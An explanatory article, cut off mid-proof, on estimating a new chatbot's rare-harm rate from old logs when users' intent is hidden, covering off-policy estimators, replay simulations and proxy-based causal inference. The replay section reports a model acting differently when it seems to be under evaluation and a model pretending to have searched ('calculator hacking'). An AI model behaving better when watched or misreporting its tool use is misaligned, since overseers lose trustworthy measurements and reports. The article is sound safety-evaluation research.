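# Estimating a new AI model's rate of rare harms from past logs when users' intent is hidden

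## The harm rate to be estimated, and what logs say about it

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one decision rule to estimate how a different rule would perform. Websites use it to compare ways of choosing adverts, and medical researchers ask the same sort of question about rules for choosing treatments. Before releasing a changed chatbot model, an AI developer can use logs of an older model's conversations to estimate how often the new one will contribute to a rare harm, such as a fraud that a user commits with the model's help. But the older model may have responded partly to signs of users' intent that are missing from the logs. The users who got full answers would then differ from those who got refusals in a way that the logs don't record.

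Proximal causal inference is a statistical method that handles this kind of hidden cause by using two imperfect proxies in place of the missing variable. Nobody seems to have published work applying it to logs of AI harms, so judging it for this purpose requires combining the statistical theory with separate research on language models.

The context $X$ is whatever the log records about a conversation before the model responds, including the request, the earlier turns and perhaps the type of account. The response type $A$ is a coarse class of output, in the simplest case a full answer ($A=1$) or a refusal ($A=0$). The harm label $Y$ is 1 if the conversation led to the harm in question and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response type in each context. The logging policy $\pi_0$ produced the records, and the candidate policy $\pi$ is the one the company wants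 to evaluate. This is the "contextual bandit" setting, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes as one where a decision maker sees a context, picks an action and learns only that action's outcome.

The target is the average harm if the candidate handled the traffic:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,m(X,a)\Big]$$

Here $m(x,a)$ is the probability of harm if the system gives response type $a$ in context $x$. This is a causal quantity, so a log alone is not enough to estimate it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that "off-policy" means only that the rule being evaluated differs from the rule that produced the log. Using the log as evidence of what the candidate would do also requires consistency (the recorded outcome is the outcome of the response the user got) and exchangeability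 (among conversations with the same recorded context, the response type is unrelated to anything else that affects harm). The formula also assumes that the traffic stays the same. If a more permissive model attracts more people with bad intentions, its real harm rate will exceed $V(\pi)$.

### Three estimators from one log

In a simple example, a log holds 10,000 conversations, half of them routine requests and half sensitive ones. The harm rates are made up and large enough to keep the arithmetic easy. The old policy fully answered 80% of the routine requests and 20% of the sensitive ones. The 4,000 full answers to routine requests led to 40 harms, the 1,000 full answers to sensitive requests led to 100, and refusals led to none, so the old harm rate was 1.4%. The candidate would fully answer every routine request and 60% of the sensitive ones.

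Reweighting counts each logged outcome in proportion to how much more often the candidate would have given that response:

$$\hat V_{\text{rew}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}\,Y_i$$

Statisticians call this inverse propensity scoring. A fully answered routine request gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a fully answered sensitive one gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. The 40 routine harms count as 50 and the 100 sensitive harms as 300, so the estimate is 350 in 10,000, or 3.5%. The method appeals to Dudík and colleagues because a company usually has a good idea of its own past policy and can even record each probability as the system acts. The drawback is variance, because a few records carry huge weights where the old policy rarely did what the candidate would often do.

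Regression instead predicts harm from context and response type, and averages the predictions over what the candidate would do:

$$\hat V_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat m(X_i,a)$$

Here the regression predicts harm in 1% of full answers to routine requests and 10% of full answers to sensitive ones, which again gives 3.5%. A regression has no large weights to make the estimate unstable. But people usually fit it without regard to the candidate, and it may be accurate mainly in the cases the old policy favoured.

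The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression and uses the reweighted errors to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X_i)\,\hat m(X_i,a)+\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i,A_i)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the analyst fits a bad regression that ignores context and predicts a 2.8% chance of harm for every full answer (140 harms in 5,000). Used alone, it gives an estimated harm rate of 2.24%. It overpredicts harms in routine contexts by 72 and underpredicts those in sensitive contexts by 72. Weighting these errors by 1.25 and 3 gives a correction of (−90 + 216)/10,000 = 1.26%, which brings the estimate back to 3.5%. A good regression would also correct for bad weights, because its errors average out to zero whatever the weights are. Either the regression or the weights can be wrong, as long as the other is right. But both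 draw on the same log, so a cause of harm that the log omits is missing from both.

### Overlap, and why texts become types

Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that the old policy must have had a nonzero chance of giving any response type that the candidate might give to the same request. If the old policy had refused every sensitive request in the small log, the estimate would miss the 300 reweighted harms from those requests and drop from 3.5% to 0.5%. Saito and Joachims (2022) show in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* that, in general, the error equals the average outcome that the candidate would produce through actions the old policy never took. Because harm cannot be negative, this error always makes the candidate look safer than it is when the outcome is harm.

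Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, discuss three remedies: restrict the actions, extrapolate the outcomes, or restrict the policies. For a safety team, that means keeping the old refusals, trusting a regression where it has no data, or considering only candidates that stay close to the old model. None of these measures what would happen if a new model answered requests the old one always refused. If the old model answered such requests occasionally, estimating the harm rate can still take a lot of data. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), some logging policies require vastly more data than others for the same precision. A cautious chatbot is probably one of the worse logging policies, since it seldom answers in the contexts where answers do the most damage.

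If $A$ were the exact text of a response, overlap would fail almost completely. The probability of a text is a product of one probability per token (a word or piece of a word), so small per-token differences between two models multiply into enormous or near-zero ratios. A common measure of the resulting loss of information is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i \rho_i)^2/\sum_i \rho_i^2$ for weights $\rho_i$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative.

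Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, logged Llama 3.3 70B's responses to 4,961 chatbot prompts and reweighted them to represent other configurations. For a larger model, a changed system prompt and a deliberately unhelpful variant, the effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7% of the log. For an identical copy of the logged model, it was 26% when it should have been about 100%, apparently because text probabilities computed after the fact are unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80% for every configuration, but the estimates still put pairs of configurations in the right order only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The logged model had rarely written the kind of text that the other configurations typically write, and adjusting the weights cannot make up for that.

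So the analyst has to group responses into types. Landesberg and Narayan allow that logs may remain usable for constrained choices, such as which tool a model calls. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, reduced each turn of a deployed health coach to a choice of tool and a choice of concise or detailed style. They left the text generator unchanged and reweighted the logs to compare rules for making those choices. At most 0.29% of the weights hit their cap of 50. The pilot had only seven users and 280 rated turns, so it shows little more than that the calculation is feasible.

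Coarse types help less when many decisions are made in sequence, because the ratios multiply again across turns. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), reweighting 500 logged courses of treatment to match a language model's choices left an effective sample size of about 2. It is therefore simplest to treat a whole conversation as one context and one response type.

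Grouping actions requires assuming that all actions within a group are equally harmful. Saito and Joachims call this assumption "no direct effect", meaning that an action may influence the outcome only through its group. Suppose that "full answer" covers both brief answers, which lead to harm 2 times in 10,000, and detailed ones, which lead to harm 20 times in 10,000. If 90% of the old model's full answers were brief, the log shows 3.8 harms per 10,000 full answers. If 90% of the candidate's are detailed, its true rate is 18.2 per 10,000, but an analyst who records only "full answer" will still report 3.8. Saito and Joachims prove that the bias grows with the variety of actions inside a group, the difference in harm between those actions, and the distance between the two models' policies. For a more capable model, that distance is large, and the other two factors probably are too.

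Finer types reduce this bias but bring back the extreme weights. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (2023) describes this tradeoff for estimators of this family. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids fixed groups. It places responses in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and matches old responses to new ones by distance. The method requires an automatic grader's errors to vary smoothly over that space. This is plausible for general quality but less so for harm, because two nearly identical answers may differ in the one detail that makes the instructions work. When estimating how often people prefer a model's responses, the method was off by about 1 to 10 percentage points, compared with 26 to 41 for plain reweighting. Even a 1-point error is far too large for estimating a harm rate of 0.06%.

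### The sampling error of a rare rate

Rare harms are hard to measure even without any of these problems. Suppose the company could simply count harms in $n$ conversations that the candidate itself handled. If the true rate is $p$, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

For a single draw, the relative error is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) notes that this grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero. The expected number of harms in the sample is $np$, so precision depends on how many harms the sample contains and hardly at all on how many harmless conversations it contains.

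With $p$ at 6 in 10,000 and $n$ at one million conversations, the expected count is 600 and the relative standard error is $1/\sqrt{600}$, or about 4%. A 95% interval would run from roughly 5.5 to 6.5 per 10,000, which is precise enough for most decisions. With 10,000 conversations, the expected count is 6 and the relative standard error is 41%. With 1,000, there is a 55% chance of seeing no harm.

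Rates of this size occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thinking or intent. These are rates of sensitive messages, so any harm the model contributes to must be rarer still. Extreme weights make the shortage worse. If the effective sample size is 0.5% of the actual one, a million records are equivalent to about 5,000, and a harm rate of 6 in 10,000 gives three expected harms.

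Labeling errors can also distort the estimate. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations, it adds 10 false harms per 10,000 conversations to a true rate of 6, and the standard error formula doesn't account for this error.

When the rare event is the text itself, a developer can partly make up for the shortage of examples by running the model again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method that estimates the probability of harmful outputs with 5% of the samples that plain sampling needs. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's weights so that rare outputs came up more often, then corrected for the alteration. In their most verifiable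 tests, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. Both methods measure what a model writes in response to a given input. They don't measure what a user then does with the output. A developer can't rerun the user, so any evidence of that has to come from the logs.

### The running example

This example uses illustrative figures that describe no real system. Users send one class of ambiguous request, such as how to open a common lock without its key, and 1% of them have harmful intent. A full answer leads to harm with probability 0.05 for these users and 0.0001 for everyone else, and refusals cause no harm. The old policy used account-level risk signals, so it fully answered 20% of the users with harmful intent and 90% of the others. The candidate model fully answers everyone. Each user sends one request, the harm labels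 are correct, and a full answer from either model is equally risky for a given user. The analyst's log contains the request, the response type and the harm label, but not the risk signals or the probabilities that the old policy derived from them.

Deployed systems have some of these features. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that some higher-risk requests go to a less capable model or get no answer, and that the company's work on refining these safeguards includes "account trust signals". OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to a less capable model. Neither page gives rates like those above.

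For one million conversations the numbers work out as follows.

| Intent | Users | Full answers, old policy | Harms, old policy | Full answers, candidate | Harms, candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Other | 990,000 | 891,000 | 89 | 990,000 | 99 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 893,000 | 189 | 1,000,000 | 599 |

The candidate's true harm rate is 599 per million, or 6.0 per 10,000. The analyst sees only the bottom row for the old policy. Regression gives 189/893,000, or 2.1 harms per 10,000 full answers, and this is also its estimate for the candidate, which fully answers everyone. Reweighting multiplies each harm by 1/0.893 = 1.12 and gives the same 2.1. The doubly robust estimator also gives 2.1, because the regression and the weights it combines both leave out intent. All three estimates are too low by a factor of almost three.

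The logs undercount harm because users with harmful intent make up 1% of the traffic but only 0.2% of the full answers. If the logs recorded intent, the analyst would weight the 100 harms from that group by 1/0.2 = 5 and the other 89 by 1/0.9 = 1.11, and would get 599 again. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes the same kind of error in comparisons between models, when user traits influence both which model handles a request and how its output scores.

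The usual checks would not reveal the mistake. Overlap holds, since the old policy fully answered some users of both kinds. Every full answer has the same modest weight, and the effective sample size is high, at 89% of the log. With 189 harms, the relative standard error is about 7%, which gives a 95% interval from 1.8 to 2.4 per 10,000, well below the true rate of 6.0. A log a hundred times as long would narrow the interval to between 2.09 and 2.15.

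## When hidden intent biases the logs, and when it does not

In the running example, the log misleads only because intent affects both how dangerous a full answer is and, through the account-level risk signals, who gets one. Suppose the old policy had ignored the risk signals and fully answered 89.3% of users at random. The log would contain as many full answers as before, but users with harmful intent would have received 1% of them, matching their share of traffic. The harm rate among full answers would then be 6.0 per 10,000, which is the correct figure for the candidate.

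Statisticians call a variable an effect modifier if it changes how much a treatment does. A confounder affects the outcome and also influences who gets the treatment. Let $e(u)$ be the probability that the old policy fully answers a user with intent $u$, and $m(u)$ the probability that a full answer to that user leads to harm. For requests with the same recorded context,

$$\mathbb{E}[m(U)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[m(U)]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(m(U),e(U)\big)}{\mathbb{E}[e(U)]}$$

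The left side is the error from applying the harm rate of the logged full answers to everyone. It is zero if either $m$ or $e$ is the same for all users. In the running example the covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.0499 × (−0.7), or −0.000346. Dividing by 0.893 gives −3.9 per 10,000, which is the estimate of 2.1 minus the true rate of 6.0.

The error is negative when the old policy gave fewer full answers to more dangerous users, as safeguards are meant to do. The better the old safeguards were at identifying those users, the more the log understates the harm of a model that answers everyone.

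### What a model can respond to

When a language model receives only text, its output depends on that text and on random sampling, so two people who send identical conversations have the same chance of a refusal, whatever their intent. If the log holds everything the model received, intent and response type are independent given the context, and intent is only an effect modifier. Jin and Syrgkanis state this independence as a formal assumption and call it natural for stateless systems, whose behaviour depends on the input and not on who is asking.

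This also holds for models trained to take intent into account. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models to comply or refuse depending on the user's intent, an approach it calls brittle when the prompt obscures that intent. When the prompt does, the model treats a locksmith and a burglar alike. If the burglar's phrasing hints at their intent and the model refuses more often because of it, that phrasing is also in the log.

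The analyst has to use that phrasing, because grouping every such message under "asks how to open a lock" discards the cue the model acted on, and the bias returns. Matching on the exact text isn't practical, because few long conversations are identical. A better option is to run the old model many times on each stored context, count how often it gives a full answer, and use that frequency as $\pi_0$ in the reweighting formula. This also avoids the unreliable text probabilities that Landesberg and Narayan encountered, but it works only if the company has kept the old model and its settings.

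### How intent gets around the text

A deployed chatbot includes more than a model that reads text, and several of its parts can let a user's intent affect the response in ways the log does not record.

Hidden intent can bias the logs when users choose which model to use, the case that Jin and Syrgkanis study. Suppose a service offers a permissive model that fully answers lock requests and a strict one that refuses them, and that 95% of users with harmful intent but only half of the others pick the permissive one. The harm rate among full answers would then be 10.4 per 10,000, higher than the true rate of 6.0. Real services also offer such choices. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), users affected by that model's cyber safeguards can easily retry their prompts on less capable models, and those who retry probably differ from those who give up.

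In the running example, hidden intent biases the logs through account signals. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for developers, says that the company may return errors, limit access to models or block an account after suspicious activity. A burglar whose earlier requests led to such a limit may get no answer to a request that looks innocent in the log. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. The model also applies stricter rules to users known or predicted to be under 18. An unlogged age prediction causes the same bias as hidden intent if an answer is more dangerous to a teenager than to an adult.

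Earlier conversations can also affect how a model responds. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of serious risk that a model can draw on in later conversations. If someone threatens a former partner in one conversation and asks how to open a lock in the next, the model may refuse because of the summary, but a log of the second conversation alone won't show the reason.

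Earlier turns cause the same problem if the analyst keeps only the last message. They also make it harder to justify treating a whole conversation as one response to its opening request. A user's second message depends on intent, and the model's second response depends on that message, so the whole conversation depends on intent even if no single response does so directly. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore limit their assumption to a single round, and statisticians have separate estimators for longer sequences.

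Privacy measures can remove context that the model had. If a log keeps the message "make this more convincing" but drops the attached file, a request to improve a job application looks the same as a request to improve a fake invoice, although the model could tell them apart. Masking names can also make a request for a company's address look identical to a request for a private person's home address.

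Human reviewers may rely on evidence that is not in any prompt. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company escalates some cases for in-depth investigation, using criteria that allow for users who never state the target, means or timing of planned violence. If a reviewer then restricts the account, later refusals depend on the reviewer's judgement.

A company can remove the bias without learning anyone's intent if it records the information its system used to decide how to respond. Suppose the risk signal in the running example is a flag, present on 90% of users with harmful intent and 2.5% of the others, and the old policy fully answers 12% of flagged users and 92% of the rest. These figures reproduce the earlier response rates of 20% for users with harmful intent and 90% for the others. Of the 189 logged harms, about 54 come from flagged users and 135 from the rest.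 Weighting them by 1/0.12 and 1/0.92 gives 452 + 147 = 599, the correct number. The weighting works even though most flagged users have no harmful intent, because intent affected the response only through the flag.

### Two problems that are not confounding

Even without confounding, an estimate from past logs can be wrong if the mix of users changes, because the formula for $V(\pi)$ assumes unchanged traffic. If the share of users with harmful intent rises from 1% to 2%, the harm rate will rise from 6.0 to 11.0 per 10,000, so an estimate of 6.0 from the old logs will be too low. This error would remain even if the company had chosen every logged response at random.

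The other problem is that a developer usually learns about a harm such as fraud or assault only if someone reports or investigates it. If the log contains the risk flag, but investigators discover 80% of the harms by flagged users and 10% of the harms by others, the reweighted estimate drops from 6.0 to 3.8 per 10,000. Correcting for the missing harms requires knowing how likely each harm was to be discovered. Recording the old policy's reasons or adjusting for intent would not correct for them.

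Investigations can also change the outcome. OpenAI says it notifies law enforcement of imminent and credible threats to others. If the police prevent an attack, the log correctly records no harm, but that record is evidence about the combined effect of the model and the police.

### Replay

When the company has stored the full contexts, it can simply give them to the candidate and grade the new responses. With $M_i'$ for the candidate's response to context $X_i$ and $g$ for the grader's verdict, the estimate is

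$$\hat V_{\text{replay}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(X_i,M_i'),\qquad M_i'\sim \text{candidate}(\cdot\mid X_i)$$

The formula doesn't use the old responses to these messages, so it doesn't matter why the old system gave them. Replay also doesn't require overlap, so the developer can see how the candidate handles even requests that the old model always refused.

But a replay has to recreate the conditions the candidate will work under once deployed. If the candidate will treat flagged accounts more cautiously, a replay without the flags will show it giving full answers too often. So the missing information that biases a log also makes a replay unrealistic, and sometimes nobody can recover it later. For example, OpenAI keeps its safety summaries only for a limited time.

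### OpenAI's deployment simulation study

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested replay on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which used the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The team sampled user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message, and had a newer model write the next response. An automatic grader checked that response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with crimes, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. After each release, the team applied the same grader to real traffic and compared the rates.

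The data covered only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attachments. These exclusions don't confound a replay, but the rates describe a selected population, which may well contain fewer people with something to hide.

The team improved its method after GPT-5.4 was released, then finalized its forecasts for that model before looking at the production results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

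When the real rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test sets of challenging prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave, were right in 7 (54%). Three of their six misses were on extremism, where the models tied because the test sets had found no violations by any of them. With smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the test sets in 16. The test sets don't cover the other categories of misbehaviour, but across all 20 categories, replay got the direction right for about 84% of changes of at least 1.5 times.

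Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test of whether replay was better). Many rates had barely changed, which made the old rate hard to improve on. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change, so replay still seems worth running, but its figures aren't precise enough to rely on alone.

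The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the prediction would have been wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own traffic. Any difference between that replay and the real rate must come from the simulated environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. Any difference between replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's must come from the conversations. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that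 the main cause was a mismatch, which it has since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed responses and the production software.

That is encouraging for replay, because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict how users will change. But the models in the study were successive versions of one product, a few months apart. Williams and colleagues caution that the results don't show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

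OpenAI has since changed how it uses the method. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared a replay of the new model with a replay of GPT-5.5, so that errors common to both would cancel. OpenAI reports that the median error from the environment fell to a factor of 1.2, but it could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the method had changed. For GPT-6 Astra, it replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says this lets it compare models "without the confounding effects" of monitoring real use.

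Coding agents also need tools, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict, so in these replays another language model simulated the tools' responses. A judge shown a real and a replayed version of a task mistook the replayed version for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Other models had produced that traffic, so the comparison is rough, but some of Astra's good behaviour may have been a response to being tested.

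### Public conversations and very rare failures

Because outside researchers don't have production logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to have their conversations published. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production data. Using WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time.

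Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to work with tools as in the others, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats. They also note that people who volunteer their conversations may avoid sensitive subjects. This is a serious limitation for a developer interested in harmful intent, though a private log restricted to consenting users may have the same problem to some extent.

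Even with production data, replay can only find failures common enough to turn up in the sample. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The rate in the running example, 6 in 10,000, is well above this floor, but it applies to a single class of request. If that class made up one in a thousand conversations, the rate across all traffic would be 6 in ten million, about an eighth of the floor. A developer who knows which requests to worry about can replay only those, then multiply the measured rate by their share of the traffic. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of oversampling for future versions. Oversampling is less useful for failures nobody has anticipated.

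### What the user does next

All 20 categories in the study describe what the model wrote or did. "Non-violent wrongdoing" means complying with a request about illegal conduct, which GPT-5.4 did in 11.4 of every 100,000 responses. Some of those requests may have come from novelists and others from thieves. Replay can count the responses but can't show how many would lead to a crime, because nobody received the replayed text. It also can't show the user's next message, since the logged one replies to the old model.

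Replay estimates how often the candidate gives each type of response, $\pi(a\mid X)$. The harm rate $V(\pi)$ also depends on the probability that such a response leads to harm, $m(X,a)$, which has to come from another source. In the running example, a replay would correctly show that the candidate fully answers all one million requests. If the developer then took the harm per full answer from the old log, the estimate would again be 2.1 per 10,000. Jin and Syrgkanis show that this problem remains even after matching on both the context and the exact output, because the users who received that output under the old system were not a random selection. They prove that replay gives the right value when a small randomised experiment supplies the outcomes.

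If the old system used only information in the log to choose its responses, the logged outcomes give a reasonable estimate of the harm from responses like the old model's. But the log contains no outcomes for instructions more detailed than any the old model wrote. Replay lets the developer generate the new model's responses without any overlap with the old model's, but the developer still needs that overlap to estimate their consequences from the log.

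An automatic grader could instead estimate the harm from the text, by judging how useful the instructions would be to a criminal. But its estimate would still depend on an assumed share of criminals among the people asking, which can't be determined from an ambiguous prompt. In the running example, a grader given both exact harm probabilities would estimate 2.1 per 10,000 if it used the 0.2% share of harmful users among the old log's full answers, and 6.0 per 10,000 if it used the true share of 1%.

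## Two proxies in place of the hidden cause

A log that records neither intent nor the old system's reasons may still contain traces of intent. Epidemiologists have used such traces for decades, at first only to detect bias. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of flu vaccination in elderly people. Vaccinated people had an 18% lower risk of going to hospital with flu, but also a 17% lower risk of going to hospital with an injury, which a flu vaccine can't prevent. They must have differed from unvaccinated people in some other way, probably by taking more care of their health.

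Epidemiologists call the injuries a negative control outcome, a variable that the hidden cause affects but the treatment can't. A harm-side proxy $W$ has the same role in a chatbot log. Suppose the log in the running example also holds a response-side proxy $Z$ and a harm-side proxy $W$, each equal to 1 for 70% of users with harmful intent and 10% of the others. Among users with the same intent, $Z$ and $W$ are unrelated to each other, to the response type and to harm. $W$ then equals 1 for 14.5% of the refused users and 10.1% of those who got full answers. Since a response can't change $W$, something that affects $W$ must also have affected who got answers. This comparison reveals confounding that the overlap check and the confidence interval didn't show.

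### Adjusting for a proxy as if it were intent

Putting $W$ into the regression in place of intent removes only about 1% of the error. The logs show 8.72 harms per 10,000 full answers where $W=1$ and 1.37 where $W=0$. Weighting these rates by the share of all users with each value, 10.6% and 89.4%, gives an estimate of 2.15 per 10,000. The unadjusted estimate was 2.12, and the true rate is 5.99.

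Adjusting for $W$ fails because the old policy also selected users within each $W$ group. Of all users with $W=1$, 6.6% have harmful intent, but of those who got full answers, only 1.5% do. Adjusting for $Z$ as well raises the estimate only to 2.3. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen note in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) that adjusting for a binary proxy generally reduces the bias but can't eliminate it.

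Kuroki and Pearl showed in 2014 that two proxies can sometimes eliminate the bias from a hidden cause, if the analyst first works out how accurately a proxy reflects that cause. Miao and colleagues proved that this first step is unnecessary. In *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning*, Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues (2020) built a general framework on that result and extended it to treatments given in sequence. In their framework, the analyst sorts the recorded variables into ordinary common causes ($X$), response-side proxies ($Z$) and harm-side proxies ($W$). In *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020) added a second way to compute the estimate, which reweights outcomes instead of predicting them.

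One such pair comes from air pollution research. To study how a day's pollution affects deaths, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018), in *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects*, used later pollution as $Z$ and earlier deaths as $W$. Later pollution can't affect that day's deaths, and that day's pollution can't affect earlier deaths, but both proxies share hidden causes with the day's figures. In data from Philadelphia, a standard analysis found a significant short-term effect on deaths, but the estimate shrank towards zero after the correction.

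### The premises

The method replaces the harm probability for each intent, which the analyst can't estimate directly, with an outcome bridge $h(W,a,X)$. This is a function of $W$ whose average, among users of any given intent, equals the harm probability for that intent. The analyst can't check this against intent, so they look for a function that satisfies an equation in recorded variables:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z,A=a,X]=\mathbb{E}[h(W,a,X)\mid Z,A=a,X]$$

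In words, wherever $Z$ predicts more harm, it must also predict an average of $h$ that is higher by the same amount. The table lists what has to be true for a solution to give the correct harm rate. $Y(a)$ is the outcome a conversation would have if the system gave response type $a$.

| Premise | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | $Y=Y(A)$ | The logged outcome is the outcome of the logged response type. |
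| No other confounding | $Y(a)\perp A\mid U,X$ | Among users with the same intent and context, the response type is unrelated to how dangerous an answer would be. |
| Valid $Z$ | $Y\perp Z\mid A,U,X$ | For anyone who knew the intent, context and response type, $Z$ would be no further help in predicting harm. |
| Valid $W$ | $W\perp(A,Z)\mid U,X$ | Among users with the same intent and context, $W$ is unrelated to the response type and to $Z$. |
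| Overlap | $P(A=a\mid U,X)>0$ | The old policy sometimes gave response type $a$ to users of every intent. |
| Bridge | Some $h$ solves the equation above | A function of $W$ can reproduce the way harm varies with $Z$. |
| Completeness | $\mathbb{E}[g(U)\mid Z,A=a,X]=0$ for all $Z$ only if $g(U)=0$ | $Z$ varies enough with intent that no difference between intents can cancel out at every value of $Z$. |

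The overlap condition is stricter here than in ordinary reweighting because it must hold for each intent as well as each context. If the old safeguards had caught every user with harmful intent, the log would contain no full answers to such users, and no proxy could make up for the missing data.

The method still depends on causal assumptions about $Z$ and $W$ that data alone can't confirm, because they concern what happens among users with the same hidden intent. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that these assumptions may still be easier to judge from knowledge of the subject than the usual assumption that the log omits nothing important. For a chatbot, whether they are easier to judge depends on how well the developer knows where each recorded variable came from.

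### The harm rate from the outcome bridge

The proof is short, and Schott (2026), in *Identifying Interventional Joint Distributions via Extended Bridge Functions*, names the premise behind each step. Write $m(u,x,a)$ for the probability of harm when a user with intent $u$ gets response type $a$ in context $x$. Because $Z$ is valid, it can help to predict harm only by helping to predict intent:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid z,a,x]=\sum_u m(u,x,a)\,P(u\mid z,a,x)$$

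Because $W$ is valid, the same is true of any function of $W$:

$$\mathbb{E}[h(W,a,x)\mid z,a,x]=\sum_u \mathbb{E}[h(W,a,x)\mid u,x]\,P(u\mid z,a,x)$$

The bridge equation makes the two left sides equal. Subtracting one line from the other gives, for every value of $z$,

$$\sum_u\Big\{m(u,x,a)-\mathbb{E}[h(W,a,x)\mid u,x]\Big\}\,P(u\mid z,a,x)=0$$

By completeness, the expression in braces must then be zero for every intent, so the average of $h$ equals the harm probability for each kind of user. It remains to average over users:

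$$\begin{aligned}
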